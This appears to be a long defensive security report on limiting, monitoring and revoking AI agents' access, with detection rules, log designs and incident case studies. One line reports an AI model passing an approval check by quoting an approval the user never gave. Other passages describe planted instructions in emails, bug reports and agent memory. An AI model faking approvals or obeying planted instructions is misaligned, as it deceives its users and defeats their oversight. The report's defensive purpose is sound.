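The reviewer also needs to see what the action will do. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the item affected and the destination, as well as the name of the service. A request to "send 9,000 files to an outside address" is much easier to refuse than a request to "use the mail connector".

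An approval check inside the agent's own software may be easy to bypass. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, passed a check by quoting an approval the user had never given. Kasselman and colleagues therefore don't count a click in the agent's window as authorisation. In their design, the authorisation server contacts the user separately, for example by phone notification, and grants access only after the user agrees. They acknowledge that current standards don't fully cover questions that come up during a task.

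Parkinson and colleagues would replace many of the questions with a budget. An agent would start with little access and get more by drawing on an allowance that refills over time. More powerful access would use more of the allowance, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The amount used would also rise as the session approached a forbidden combination. Under Meta's rule, for example, an agent that already had two of the three risky properties would use three times the basic amount for further access, and could not get the third property at all. Extra access would expire automatically. Nobody has tested the idea, and a model has no built-in reason to save its allowance, but the hard limit would apply whether or not it did.

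### Which method suits which type of agent?

The table gives the most suitable method for a typical agent of each type. In each case, the company should first remove access that no task needs.

| | Most suitable method | What it leaves exposed | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Custom-built agent** | Task-scoped credentials, with the user's identity passed on if there is a user | Whatever the current task needs | Tasks stall when the credential is too narrow, especially open-ended ones |
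| **Productivity agent** | Read-only scopes where possible, and approval before anything leaves the company | All the mail and files the user can open | The user has to be available, and the agent can't send messages unattended |
| **Coding agent** | Separate limits for each sub-agent inside a sandbox, and approval before publishing or changing live systems | Whatever the permitted commands can do | Slower work and some failed repairs |

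Task-scoped credentials suit custom-built agents because the company usually controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and much of the work is repetitive. A refund agent does much the same thing for every customer, so a programmer can list the access it needs without relying on a classifier to predict it. Noyan's results don't cover such agents directly, though, because his requests all come from employees and he left out agents that run without a user. An approval gate is also awkward for a nightly job, which would have to wait until someone arrived in the morning.

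The company can do much less by itself to narrow a productivity agent's access. Google and Microsoft define the scopes, and none of the Gmail scopes compared earlier can limit an assistant to the 40 messages it has to summarise. But the user is normally present and can approve each outside message before it is sent. Few people send so many that this would be a burden, though they would still have to read each one. The approval also has to cover links, images and shared files.

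The direct evidence for splitting up access is strongest for coding agents, because of CapScope, but few developers can use CapScope yet. A developer can get some of the benefit by having one agent read bug reports from strangers and another, with no access to the reports, change the code. But if the first agent writes instructions for the second, an instruction planted in a bug report can still reach the second agent, so a person should probably read what passes between the two.

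Narrow access can also generate more permission requests than people can review carefully, which undoes its benefits. If a company's agents handle 1,000 tasks a day and 23% of them need a permission the agent lacks, someone has to deal with 230 requests. At two minutes each, that is nearly eight hours' work, and whoever does it will soon start approving everything. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way push people towards tools with less oversight. OpenAI has an interest in keeping agents convenient because it sells them, but its warning matches what developers already do with sandboxes that block their builds.

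Noyan's system has an observe-only mode that would let a company measure how many tasks a limit would stop before enforcing it. The agent keeps its existing access while the system records each action it would have blocked. The company can enforce a limit with some confidence if it would have stopped one task in a hundred, but a limit that would have stopped one in four needs more work.

### What do governments and standards bodies ask for?

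Official advice favours narrow access, but much of it is still provisional. The most complete document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies published it in May 2026, and it tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) summarised it in a blog post that New Business reprinted. The post advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks, which would probably exclude paying invoices.

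The NCSC also wants agents to have the least access they need for the shortest time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, it added practical advice on sandboxes, human oversight and access. DIGIT reports that the advice is to give each agent its own identity, separate from those of human users, and only the permissions for its assigned task. This would rule out running a coding agent under the developer's own account, which is the usual practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the August advice.

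In the US, NIST runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative and has drafted plans for a separate project on agents' identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February, describes the project. The paper places no requirements on anyone. NIST used it to ask which standards companies already use and what problems are new with agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST would rather adapt existing standards such as OAuth than invent new ones, and wants companies to be able to trace an agent's action to the person who delegated it. Comments closed on 2 April. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a NIST talk scheduled for 10 November.

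The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the most specific. They want every agent to have one unique identifier and short-lived credentials, and to request only the scopes its task needs. They call fixed API keys "an antipattern", and they would never give the model itself access to a credential. A coding agent that can open a settings file containing a key does not meet that last requirement.

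The six editors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity services. One editor argued at a June meeting that AI is software and that new standards should only fill gaps in existing ones (IETF, *WIMSE Interim* minutes, 2026). The IETF's working group on software identities has since adopted the document, and by 9 September a new working-group draft had replaced the version by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, but doesn't make it a standard.

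Their July version also leaves unresolved how to turn a plain-language request into a list of permissions, which it treats as a separate planning step. In Noyan's system, that step left 23% of tasks without something they needed.

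## What should be monitored for each type?

Even if a company limits an agent to the access its current task needs, that access can still be misused, either by an attacker or by mistake. Monitoring rarely prevents the first misuse. It helps the company find out that something happened, which agent did it and what changed, but only if the company was already keeping the right records.

### Which record do all three types need?

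OpenAI's list of the minimum data to collect suits any agent. Each record should identify who or what started the task, which agent acted, what information and policy it worked from, which tool it used and on what, what a person or a control approved or refused, and what changed. It should also include a reference number or similar link to the company's other security logs.

The table fills in this record for the invented finance agent, which replaced a supplier's bank details after reading a planted instruction.

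| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| **Who or what started the task** | An email from the supplier; no user present |
| **Agent and task** | Finance agent; update the supplier's payment terms |
| **Information and policy** | Supplier guide, by document number; payment policy, version 12 |
| **Tool and destination** | "Change supplier record", in the supplier database |
| **Approvals and refusals** | Allowed; no approval needed |
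| **Result** | Bank account changed from one ending 0412 to one ending 7790 |
| **Link to other logs** | The database's own change number |

The agent's credential permitted everything in this record. The only odd thing is that the agent was asked to update payment terms but entered a new bank account. A reviewer or a simple rule can catch the mismatch only if the log records the task and the result together. In a database log that records only the agent and the changed field, the change would look routine.

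OpenAI also wants responders to be able to distinguish unsafe attempts that a control blocked from those that went through. Blocked attempts are worth recording because they may be the first sign of an attack. In the CapScope test, for example, agents tried to carry out the planted action in 34 runs and succeeded in three, so a log of completed actions would have missed the other 31.

### Why isn't one log enough?

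OpenAI describes three sources of telemetry. An access gateway is a checkpoint between agents and company systems, and its log records what an agent tried to do and with what authority. Endpoint telemetry comes from the laptop or server where the agent runs and records which programs ran and the machine's state. Harness telemetry covers the task, the tool calls and the credentials used, so it often explains why the agent acted.

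Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to build the project with the malicious dependency described earlier. The package's script reads her SSH key and sends it to an unknown server. The three logs would then contain roughly this:

- **Harness:** the developer asked for a build, a rule allowed the command, and the build succeeded.
- **Endpoint:** the build started a script, which opened a key file and connected to an unfamiliar address.
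- **Gateway:** nothing, until the thief uses the key on a company server, and then a login with a valid key.

An investigator needs the harness, endpoint and gateway logs to connect the stolen key to the build. The harness log looks harmless by itself. The endpoint log looks alarming but doesn't record why the script ran, and the gateway log shows the developer logging in.

Records are easier to connect if they share an identifier. Claude Code assigns the same prompt ID to all events that follow from one prompt. If a company also turns on tracing, Claude Code passes an identifier to the shell commands it runs, and programs built to use it can link their own records to it. A malicious script won't do this, so the investigator has to match its activity by time and by which program started it.

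### Custom-built agents: watch the role and the calls between agents

Custom-built agents are in some ways the easiest to monitor because the company owns most of the logs, each agent has its own identity, and many do the same thing every day. A nightly reporting agent might call three services at 2 a.m. and read about the same number of orders each night. A call to a fourth service, a run at noon, or ten times the usual number of orders would be worth investigating.

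The hard part is that a thief using the agent's credentials appears in the logs under the agent's name. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* is a detection rule written for this problem. Elastic sells the log-search software on which the rule runs. Its documentation states that "the anomalous service usage, not the identity, is the detectable signal". The rule works on CloudTrail, AWS's record of calls to its services:

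1. Every five minutes, it searches recent calls for those made under a role with an AgentCore name.
2. It discards failed calls and calls to services that AgentCore agents normally use, such as model access, logging and the store of program images.
3. If the role has never called one of the remaining services before, the rule raises an alert.

An investigator then checks where the call came from. A call from an outside network strongly suggests that someone has stolen the credentials. The most likely cause of a false alarm is a new feature, because an agent will also call an AWS service for the first time after developers connect it to that service.

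The rule would catch a thief who uses a stolen role to explore the account. But it ignores all calls to AgentCore itself and to the image store, so it would have missed most of what Zenity's researchers did. It might have caught them fetching stored keys, depending on which service held the keys. It also can't detect theft from a database the agent already uses. Because it discards failed calls, it raises no alert when a thief tries twenty services and all of them refuse. A company could add a second rule for refusals and a third for calls from outside its own networks.

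The rule also recognises roles by name. If a company calls its role "refund-agent-prod", the rule ignores it until someone changes the filter.

Calls between agents are harder to follow because CloudTrail doesn't record someone starting a session or invoking an agent unless the customer turns on additional logging. It does record the creation of an agent, code interpreter or similar resource by default. Elastic's companion rule, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, raises an alert when someone creates one of these resources and attaches a role to it. An attacker who is allowed to attach roles could do this to gain the permissions of a more powerful role.

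A company that does turn it on should look for calls between agents that have never called each other, since most agents call only a few others. In the ServiceNow test, the sign would have been a ticket-sorting agent suddenly calling one that sends email. The record also needs to name the user or event that started the chain of calls, because otherwise each call looks like a normal request from a trusted agent.

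AWS's logs also cover only activity within AWS, so when an agent fetches orders with a separate client credential, the record is in the order system. For agents built on Anthropic's kit, a trace can partly fill this gap by linking the agent's actions to the commands it runs.

### Productivity agents: watch grants, reads and sharing

For productivity agents, the company depends on what the provider chooses to log. ChatGPT Enterprise offers quite a lot. According to Elastic, which makes a connector for these logs, OpenAI exports separate records of:

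- users linking and unlinking apps, with the user and network address;
- requests to connected apps, including the input and any items the app returned;
- workspace agents' runs, connector calls, memory access and triggers;
- conversations, logins and changes by administrators.

The record of returned items is the most useful of these for investigating a theft. If a user asked for her travel policy and the assistant also retrieved three contracts and a salary list, those files would appear in the record. The logs are available for at most 30 days, so a company has to copy them regularly to its own systems.

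Anthropic's Claude Cowork can send a company events about prompts, tool calls and permission decisions, but only after an administrator sets this up. Current versions send metadata without the text of prompts or the details of tool calls. The setting covers Cowork sessions on the user's computer but not coding sessions in the same desktop app. Those are configured separately, so a company that sets up only one could easily believe it is monitoring both.

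Neither provider's log can show what a thief does with a stolen token, because the thief doesn't use the agent. Drift's customers would have found the bulk exports in Salesforce's records. Grants, shared files and mailbox rules also change inside the service that holds the data, such as Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. The company should therefore collect that service's audit log as well as the agent's.

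What counts as normal varies a lot between employees. A recruiter's assistant reads attachments from strangers all day, while a payroll clerk's might never do so. It is therefore more useful to compare an agent with its own history than with the average assistant. Four kinds of event probably justify an alert:

- **A new grant with broad permissions**, such as full mailbox access for an app that nobody else in the company uses.
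- **Reads that don't fit the request**, such as 3,000 messages for a summary of this morning's mail.
- **The first time an agent shares a file or folder with an outside address.**
- **A new mailbox rule that forwards or hides messages.** Most people rarely create one, so a company can afford to check each with the user.

A fifth thing to monitor would be changes to an assistant's memory, where the provider records them. ChatGPT's workspace-agent log includes memory access, but as of April 2026, Microsoft's audit log didn't cover memory actions in Copilot.

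The main gap in monitoring is small leaks. In EchoLeak and its successors, no access grant changed and nobody shared a file. The log might show which documents the assistant retrieved, but a company would have little reason to check it until a researcher or victim reported a problem.

### Coding agents: watch what happens beneath the command

A coding agent's harness records the commands the agent runs, but much of the damage happens in the programs those commands start. The table shows how much Anthropic's telemetry for Claude Code records. The company using Claude Code has to turn the telemetry on, and has to enable a further setting to record the text of commands, file paths and web addresses.

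| What to watch | What Claude Code can record | What needs another log |
|---|---|---|
| **Child processes** | The command and whether it succeeded | The programs that the command started |
| **Secret files** | Paths opened with the agent's file tool | Files opened by a script |
| **Outbound connections** | Web addresses opened with the agent's web tool | Connections made by a command |
| **Package installs** | The install command | What the package did during installation |
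| **Repository changes** | The commit's ID and branch | Changes on the code host, such as new access rights |
| **Permissions** | Changes of permission mode, plugin installs, and the hooks active in each session | Which permission rule allowed a call |

Without the further setting, the record of a shell command shows that the command ran, how long it took and whether it succeeded. A test run and a command that prints a password file could look identical.

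The inventory of hooks is particularly useful because it shows whether each hook came from the developer's own settings or from the project. A company could raise an alert whenever a project hook, like the one in Check Point's demonstration, appears for the first time.

A malicious project may also be able to stop the recording. Anthropic doesn't let a project's settings turn telemetry on or redirect it, but those settings can turn off a type of telemetry unless the company has set that option centrally. Companies should therefore set it centrally, and treat a machine that sends no telemetry as a possible warning when its developer is clearly using the agent.

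Codex has similar records and gaps. *Codex CLI Observability*, a practitioner's guide from April 2026, lists events that record each session's sandbox settings and approval policy, and whether Codex allowed each tool call. But Codex sent no telemetry when another program ran it as an MCP server. OpenAI's *Governance* page describes a separate export of prompts, responses and user details. The export covers only people who sign in through ChatGPT, so it misses developers who switch to an API key.

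API keys also make it harder to identify the developer in Claude Code's records. The records normally include the developer's account and email address. With a direct API key, or a model accessed through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, they include only a random installation ID and a session ID unless the company adds the developer's name. When people start a session from a shared Slack channel, Claude works under the organisation's identity, so the usual user fields don't show who made the request.

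Some attacks don't involve the agent. On 29 October 2026, an attacker distributed a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension through Cursor's extension marketplace. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). No prompt or tool call preceded it, so a log of the agent's actions would probably have contained nothing unusual. The attack left several signs on the machine: a new key permitting remote login, a new program set to start with the computer, and attempts to connect to an unknown server about every minute.

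The table brings the three types together.

| | Custom-built agent | Productivity agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main log sources** | Cloud audit log, the agent's own traces, and logs of the databases and applications it uses | The provider's export, and the audit logs of the connected mail, file and chat services | Endpoint monitoring, harness events, and the code host's log |
| **Normal pattern** | The same few services, at similar times and in similar amounts | Reads that fit the user's requests and usual work | Many commands, file changes and package installs, mostly within one project |
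| **Signs that warrant an alert** | A service or partner agent it has never used; its role in use from outside; many refusals | New broad grants; bulk reads; first outside sharing; forwarding rules | A build script reading keys; unknown destinations; new project hooks; sandbox or telemetry switched off |
| **Blind spots** | Calls between agents, if logging is off; misuse of services it already uses | Stolen tokens, in the provider's log; small leaks through images or links | Programs started by a permitted command, in the harness log; use through an API key |

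### What if misuse looks like normal work?

All these signs depend on the attacker doing something unusual. Mascellino reports BeyondTrust's warning that a thief's use of an AgentCore role could look like legitimate application activity. An attacker who reads only the tables the agent normally reads, at the usual time and in modest amounts, may not trigger any rule.

Uber had this problem in 2026 with Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs AI models for other companies. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and says that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and that its alerts never fired (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Antipov reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that the attacker stole their personal data, including names, addresses and dates of birth.

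The credentials belonged to a supplier, but an agent's role would pose the same problem. Fireworks was supposed to read data in that environment, so a rule that flags unauthorised users could not have detected the attacker. Volume or network address might have revealed the attack if Uber had been checking them. David recommends restricting the network locations from which a supplier's key works. This is better than an alert because a stolen key fails outside those locations whether or not anyone notices the theft.

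Coding agents, by contrast, can look like intruders when they are doing ordinary work. One may install a package, read a configuration file that holds a key, contact a server it has never used and start dozens of programs within a minute. The specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute warn that an AI coding tool running many processes will look suspicious to an older detection system, even though the tool is working as designed. According to Help Net Security, they concluded that methods built to model human users don't carry over to agents, which need their own models.

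Excluding the coding agent from the rules would stop the false alarms, but an attacker acting through the agent could then go undetected. It seems better to exclude only specific combinations of process and action, such as a package manager contacting the company's package registry. A package's install script opening an SSH key is suspicious whoever started the installation.

### What does a 30-day baseline cost?

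The AWS and SANS specialists advise companies to start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules. A month covers several weekly cycles and usually one month-end, so a company can learn what its agents normally do. But Help Net Security points out that these agents keep running while the company collects the data.

The invented custom-built agent from the earlier ranking gives a rough estimate of the cost. It faces 10 attacks a year, and 2% succeed, each costing €300,000. That is 0.2 successful attacks a year, so the 30-day baseline has about a 1.6% chance of including one, with an expected loss of about €5,000. Most companies would probably accept that for one agent. With 40 such agents, the chance that at least one is successfully attacked during the month is nearly 50%.

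A baseline can also be wrong. If an attacker is already using the agent's role when the month begins, the system will treat the theft as normal behaviour. A quarterly job may not run during that month, in which case its first run afterwards will set off an alert. Each new tool or model can change how the agent works, so the company has to repeat some of the collection.

Many useful rules don't need a baseline, so a company can switch them on from the first day. For example, a refund agent should never change access rights, and a forwarding rule to an outside address should be checked. The company can add rules for unusual volumes and times later, once it has a baseline. Default-deny, which the AWS and SANS specialists consider the most important control, also works immediately, because a policy engine refuses any tool call that no rule permits.

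### How often will an alert be right?

Elastic rates the AgentCore role rule as high severity, with a risk score of 73, but doesn't publish a detection or false-alarm rate for it. Anthropic supplies only raw events for Claude Code and leaves baselines, anomaly detection and alerts to the customer. A company therefore has to measure for itself how well its rules work.

Real attacks are rare, so even a rule with a low false alarm rate can produce alerts that are almost all false. Suppose a company's 50 coding agents run 10,000 commands a day, and a rule catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless commands. That is 50 false alarms a day, or 12,500 in a working year. If two attacks a year succeed, the rule catches 1.8 of them on average, so about one alert in 7,000 is real. At five minutes each, checking the alerts takes more than four hours a day, and the security team will soon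 expect every alert to be false, as happens with approval fatigue.

Requiring two signs together greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the same agents run 500 sessions a day, and 2% of harmless sessions read a secret file while 2% contact a new destination. Either sign alone produces 10 false alarms a day. If the two are unrelated, both appear in only 0.04% of sessions, or about one false alarm a week. Requiring both also misses more attacks, because if each sign appears in 90% of attacks, both appear in about 81%. In real work, false alarms would be more frequent because the signs are often related. For example, a developer deploying to a new server needs both a key and a new destination.

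The 90% in these examples is invented. A company can measure its own rate by staging harmless attacks, such as planting a decoy key in a project, having a script read it, and checking whether anyone gets an alert. If 17 of 20 tests raise an alert, the measured rate is 85%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Even 20 tests will reveal a rule that never fires, such as one with the wrong role name in its filter.

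Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test of YoloFS for file damage, but its 11 tasks in tiny projects are too few to predict how often a monitor would catch a real attack.

### How did stored agent sessions help an attacker?

Detailed records make detection easier, but they are also worth stealing. The tampered extension was the last step in an attack that began with stored records of what coding agents had done. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket so that the two companies could share data. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, describes what happened after Fireworks exposed the key:

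1. The attacker copied coding agent traces, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, which meant that Cursor could use them to train models.
2. A small number of traces contained credentials that nobody had redacted. The attacker used these to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used.
3. Those tools held archived source code, customer support conversations, and more credentials, which users had sent to the support team.
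4. With another stolen credential, the attacker placed the tampered extension in the cache that served Cursor's marketplace.

The extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. Phorion, the security company that reported it, thought it came from Open VSX, the public marketplace that Cursor copies. Cursor says Open VSX never had the malicious version.

Cursor says the exposed traces came from fewer than 0.05% of users, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. But an attacker needs only one working credential that gives access to something useful. Cursor's own monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company found no attacker activity after 1 November, when it blocked the last attempt.

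Cursor had kept these traces to train models rather than for security. But a company that records every prompt, command and result for security monitoring collects much the same data.

Chat transcripts from Notion, which makes workplace notes software, leaked through Fireworks in the same period. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that most of them had no authors' names or workspace IDs but still contained everything users had typed. Removing names protects users' identities, but anyone who gets the transcripts could still use a password or key pasted into a chat.

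### How much should a company record, and for how long?

Advice conflicts on how much content to keep. The AWS and SANS specialists want every prompt, tool call and response kept in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of decisions, with as little content as possible. Storage that nobody can alter prevents an intruder from erasing evidence, but it also prevents the company from removing a password it later finds there. OpenAI's approach seems the better default, with full content kept only for the agents that could do the most harm.

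Redaction means removing or masking sensitive content. The safest form is never to record it. By default, Claude Code's events include the length of a prompt but not its text, and they leave out the arguments of tool calls. The other form is to scan the text for secrets and mask them, which is less reliable because a password can be an ordinary word. Masking should happen before the data reaches permanent storage, because anyone who can read an unmasked copy can see the secrets in it.

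Details of the settings can undermine either form. When a company chooses to record prompts, Claude Code has put the text in two fields since version 2.1.287, so a filter that masks only the older field leaves the text visible in the other. Turning on prompt recording also records Claude's answers unless the company switches that off separately. In Cowork, even the metadata includes the paths of folders the user has connected, and a folder name such as "Redundancies 2027" can itself reveal sensitive information. Some older Cowork versions also sent the text of prompts and answers by default, so Anthropic advises companies that want only metadata to set this explicitly.

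A company can often log a reference to content instead of the content itself. The finance agent's record gives the supplier guide's document number, and an investigator with the right permissions can use it to open the guide. Leaving out the guide's text also keeps the attacker's planted instruction out of the logs, where an agent reviewing them might follow it.

How long to keep session content depends partly on how many working keys would build up in the archive. If a company records 500 full sessions a day and one in 1,000 contains a working key, the archive will hold 15 keys after 30 days and about 180 after a year, unless someone has replaced them. Most of the traces in the Cursor breach were from 2025, so a limit of a few months would have removed much of what the attacker took.

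Deleting logs too soon makes incidents harder to investigate, though. Fireworks found unauthorised use of its credentials on 6 October 2026, and Antipov describes a further intrusion on 24 October. Notion did not have a confirmed list of what it had lost until 8 November, 33 days after the first discovery. By then, a customer that kept logs for 30 days would no longer have had those from 6 October.

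A reasonable compromise is to keep metadata for about a year and full content for a few weeks, with a way to preserve relevant sessions once an investigation begins. Metadata is less dangerous to hold and is usually enough to show which agent did what and when.

The copies on developers' machines also need a time limit. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after 30 days by default, but only when someone starts the program. If a developer stops using it, her transcripts stay on the laptop, along with any passwords in them. Claude Code can report each clean-up as an event, so a company can look for machines that have stopped sending these events.

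## How is an agent stopped and its access withdrawn?

An agent may still be working when the company confirms that an alert is real. The company then has to stop the work and withdraw the agent's access, which OpenAI treats as separate operations. Ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and work under way may continue after the company revokes a credential.

Suppose a refund agent receives a one-hour credential at 2 p.m. and an attacker copies it. If the company shuts the agent down at 2:10 and does nothing else, the attacker can use the copy for another 50 minutes. If the company only revokes the credential, the copy stops working, but the agent may get a new credential and keep working. The agent may also have already scheduled 30 refunds with a payment service, which will send them whether or not the agent is running.

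The AWS figures in the table come from the AWS security blog and from AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* and *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*.

| What is still active | How long it lasts if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|
| **AWS credentials for a role** | One hour by default, up to 12 hours |
| **Temporary AWS credentials in general** | 15 minutes to 36 hours |
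| **The machine behind an AgentCore session** | 15 minutes when idle and 8 hours in total by default; up to 14 days on some machines |
| **OAuth access token** | Commonly about an hour, but each service sets its own limit |
| **OAuth refresh token** | Often until someone revokes it |
| **API key for a model provider** | Usually until someone disables it |

Advice differs on how much to shut down. According to Help Net Security, the specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute want to act on credentials, outgoing traffic, tools and data access at the same time. OpenAI would revoke the narrowest authority affected, so that other work can continue. OpenAI's approach is better if responders know what the attacker reached, but they rarely do in the first few minutes, so it seems safer to block broadly and then restore access piece by piece.

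The AWS and SANS specialists also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a set threshold. OpenAI recommends limiting automatic responses to small, well-defined steps that a company has approved beforehand. Suspending one refund agent would qualify, since a false alarm would only delay some refunds.

### Custom-built agents: stop the sessions and block the role

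For an agent on AgentCore, a sensible order is:

1. Turn off whatever starts the agent, such as a schedule or an incoming email. Otherwise the next email starts a new session.
2. Stop every running session. AWS's *Stop a running session* describes an operation that takes effect immediately, but it ends one session at a time and needs that session's ID. AWS therefore recommends keeping track of active sessions.
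3. Stop the tools separately. AWS's *StopCodeInterpreterSession* and AWS's *StopBrowserSession* describe different operations for code interpreters and browsers, each with its own session ID.
4. Block the execution role, and replace any credentials the agent holds for systems outside AWS.
5. Check the agent's memory, other agents' memories and any work it passed on.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because AWS has two ways to block a role. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, revoking a role's active sessions cancels only credentials issued before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it. An attacker who controls a running agent could therefore wait half a minute and get new credentials that work.

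The other way is to deny the role all actions. This also blocks new credentials, because AWS checks the role's permissions at every request. The change can take a few minutes to take effect. If the company lifts the denial after two hours, a stolen credential that is valid for 12 hours will work again. The company should deny all actions first, then revoke the old sessions before it puts a repaired agent back into service.

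Some resources, such as storage buckets, have their own access policies. If one of these policies names the role, AWS advises adding a denial there too.

Both methods affect everyone who uses the role. In the invented account where 20 agents share one role, blocking the role to stop one agent would stop all 20. AWS can instead block a single "source identity", a label attached when someone takes on a role. The label can't change and stays with the session if the holder moves to another role. But this works only if the company was attaching these labels before the incident.

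Waiting for a session to time out doesn't reliably stop an agent. At the time limit, AWS shuts down the machine, but the session can resume on a new one. Installing a repaired version isn't enough either, because running sessions keep using the old code until they end.

Blocking an agent's role doesn't stop a task that a second agent has already accepted from it, because the second agent usually runs in its own session and under its own role. The company has to find these delegated tasks in its call logs and stop them individually. It also has to clear or restore any altered memory before restarting an agent, because new credentials would not remove a planted instruction like the one in Zenity's demonstration.

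### Productivity agents: revoke the grant and undo the changes

The company should pause the agent's scheduled tasks and revoke its grant at every service the user connected. It must also revoke the refresh token, or the agent's server can use it to get a new access token. An access token that the server already holds may keep working until it expires, depending on how the service checks it.

A company can measure this delay by connecting the agent to a test account, revoking the grant, and repeatedly asking the agent to read newly arrived messages. If the agent can still read new messages 40 minutes later, responders know that revocation isn't immediate. OpenAI recommends drills of this general kind before giving agents broad autonomy.

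Withdrawing access may also require suspending the agent's own account and invalidating its sessions and tokens. OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers* describes a Claude user, De Swardt, who had paused his scheduled Cowork tasks and turned off cloud execution. His usage still rose from 45% to 55% of his allowance while he did no work. Anthropic agreed that something was wrong, suspended his paid account, and invalidated all his sessions and Claude Code tokens.

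His case doesn't establish who was using the account, but thieves do use stolen sessions this way. Anthropic has warned of malware that copies a logged-in Claude session from a user's device, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026). Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data stolen from 5,871 infected machines and found thousands of still-working session tokens for technology and AI companies. Okta sells identity security, but its finding fits Anthropic's warning. A user in this position should first remove the malware, so that it can't copy the next session, and then end all sessions.

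Revoking access doesn't reverse what the agent has already changed.

| What the agent left behind | Why it survives revocation | Repair | What the repair can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing link** | The file service accepts the link without the agent | Remove the link and any outside guests | Copies already downloaded |
| **Mailbox rule** | The mail service applies it to each new message | Delete the rule and check forwarding addresses | Messages already forwarded |
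| **Stored memory** | The assistant uses it in later conversations | Delete the entry | Decisions based on its advice |
| **Email or document with a planted instruction** | The assistant can retrieve it again | Move it out of the assistant's reach | Anything the agent did after reading it |

The company should look for changes since the first suspicious event, which may have happened weeks before the alert. It should save copies as evidence and finish the repairs before reconnecting the agent.

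### Coding agents: isolate the machine and replace its secrets

A program started by a coding agent may keep running in the background after the agent is closed, so it is safer to disconnect the machine from the network first. On a build server, the company should cancel the job and take the machine out of service so that it doesn't receive another project's code.

Isolation doesn't stop someone from using copied keys elsewhere, so the company also has to replace the keys from a clean machine. An incident in March 2026 shows why both isolation and key replacement matter. A researcher at METR was running agents on a personal rented server that held an API key for public AI models. METR (2026) reports that a flaw in an AI-written app silently turned off the login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days.

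An attacker got an agent to reveal METR's API key and added an SSH key for later access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The misuse lasted three weeks, partly because METR's researchers routinely generate a lot of model traffic. If METR had replaced only the API key and put the new one on the same server, the attacker could have returned for it. METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced credentials and wiped the laptop.

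The list of secrets to replace should include every secret the agent could read, even if the logs show that it opened only one file. Zeltser's *Securing API keys on your workstation* recommends two free tools, bagel, which looks for secrets across a computer, and TruffleHog, which finds keys in Git projects and can test whether they still work. Repeating that test after revoking the keys shows whether the revocation succeeded.

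The list should also include secrets stored on connected platforms. In the April 2026 breach of Vercel, a web application host, anyone with internal access could read stored credentials that customers had not marked as sensitive, according to Trend Micro (2026).

A developer's cloud login can also remain active after the agent is stopped. AWS says its command-line tool renews role credentials in the background, so a job can continue until the developer's sign-in session expires. Some connected applications remain accessible for up to an hour after that.

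A company can't always revoke a secret immediately without disrupting its customers. OpenAI's *Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how a misconfigured build process potentially exposed the material used to sign its Mac apps. OpenAI scheduled the old certificate's full revocation for 8 May, after which macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with it. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how, after a later attack, OpenAI worked with platform providers to stop new approvals under the old certificates until it could revoke them. OpenAI also checked past approvals and its published software for unauthorised changes, and found no sign of compromise.

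A similar review should cover every commit, release and package that the agent could have changed. The agent's commits may carry the developer's name, so she has to confirm which ones she made. The team should also check hooks, instruction files and dependencies. A malicious hook in the shared project will return if she wipes her laptop and downloads the project again.

### What happened in the OpenCode Console breach?

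OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. Its separate Console service lets a team share access to AI models by storing the team's API keys and attaching them to requests, so members never see the keys. On 17 October 2026, OpenCode confirmed that someone had broken into Console the night before (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

The breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside model providers. OpenCode emailed them that an intruder had accessed an old system the company was shutting down, and might have obtained their saved keys for providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google keys were also at risk. Keys stored only in the OpenCode app on a user's machine were not affected.

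Deleting a key from Console doesn't disable it at the provider, as Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* points out. Affected users had to revoke the old key at each provider, create a new one and check their bills. Teams then had to update every build server, settings file and application that used the old keys.

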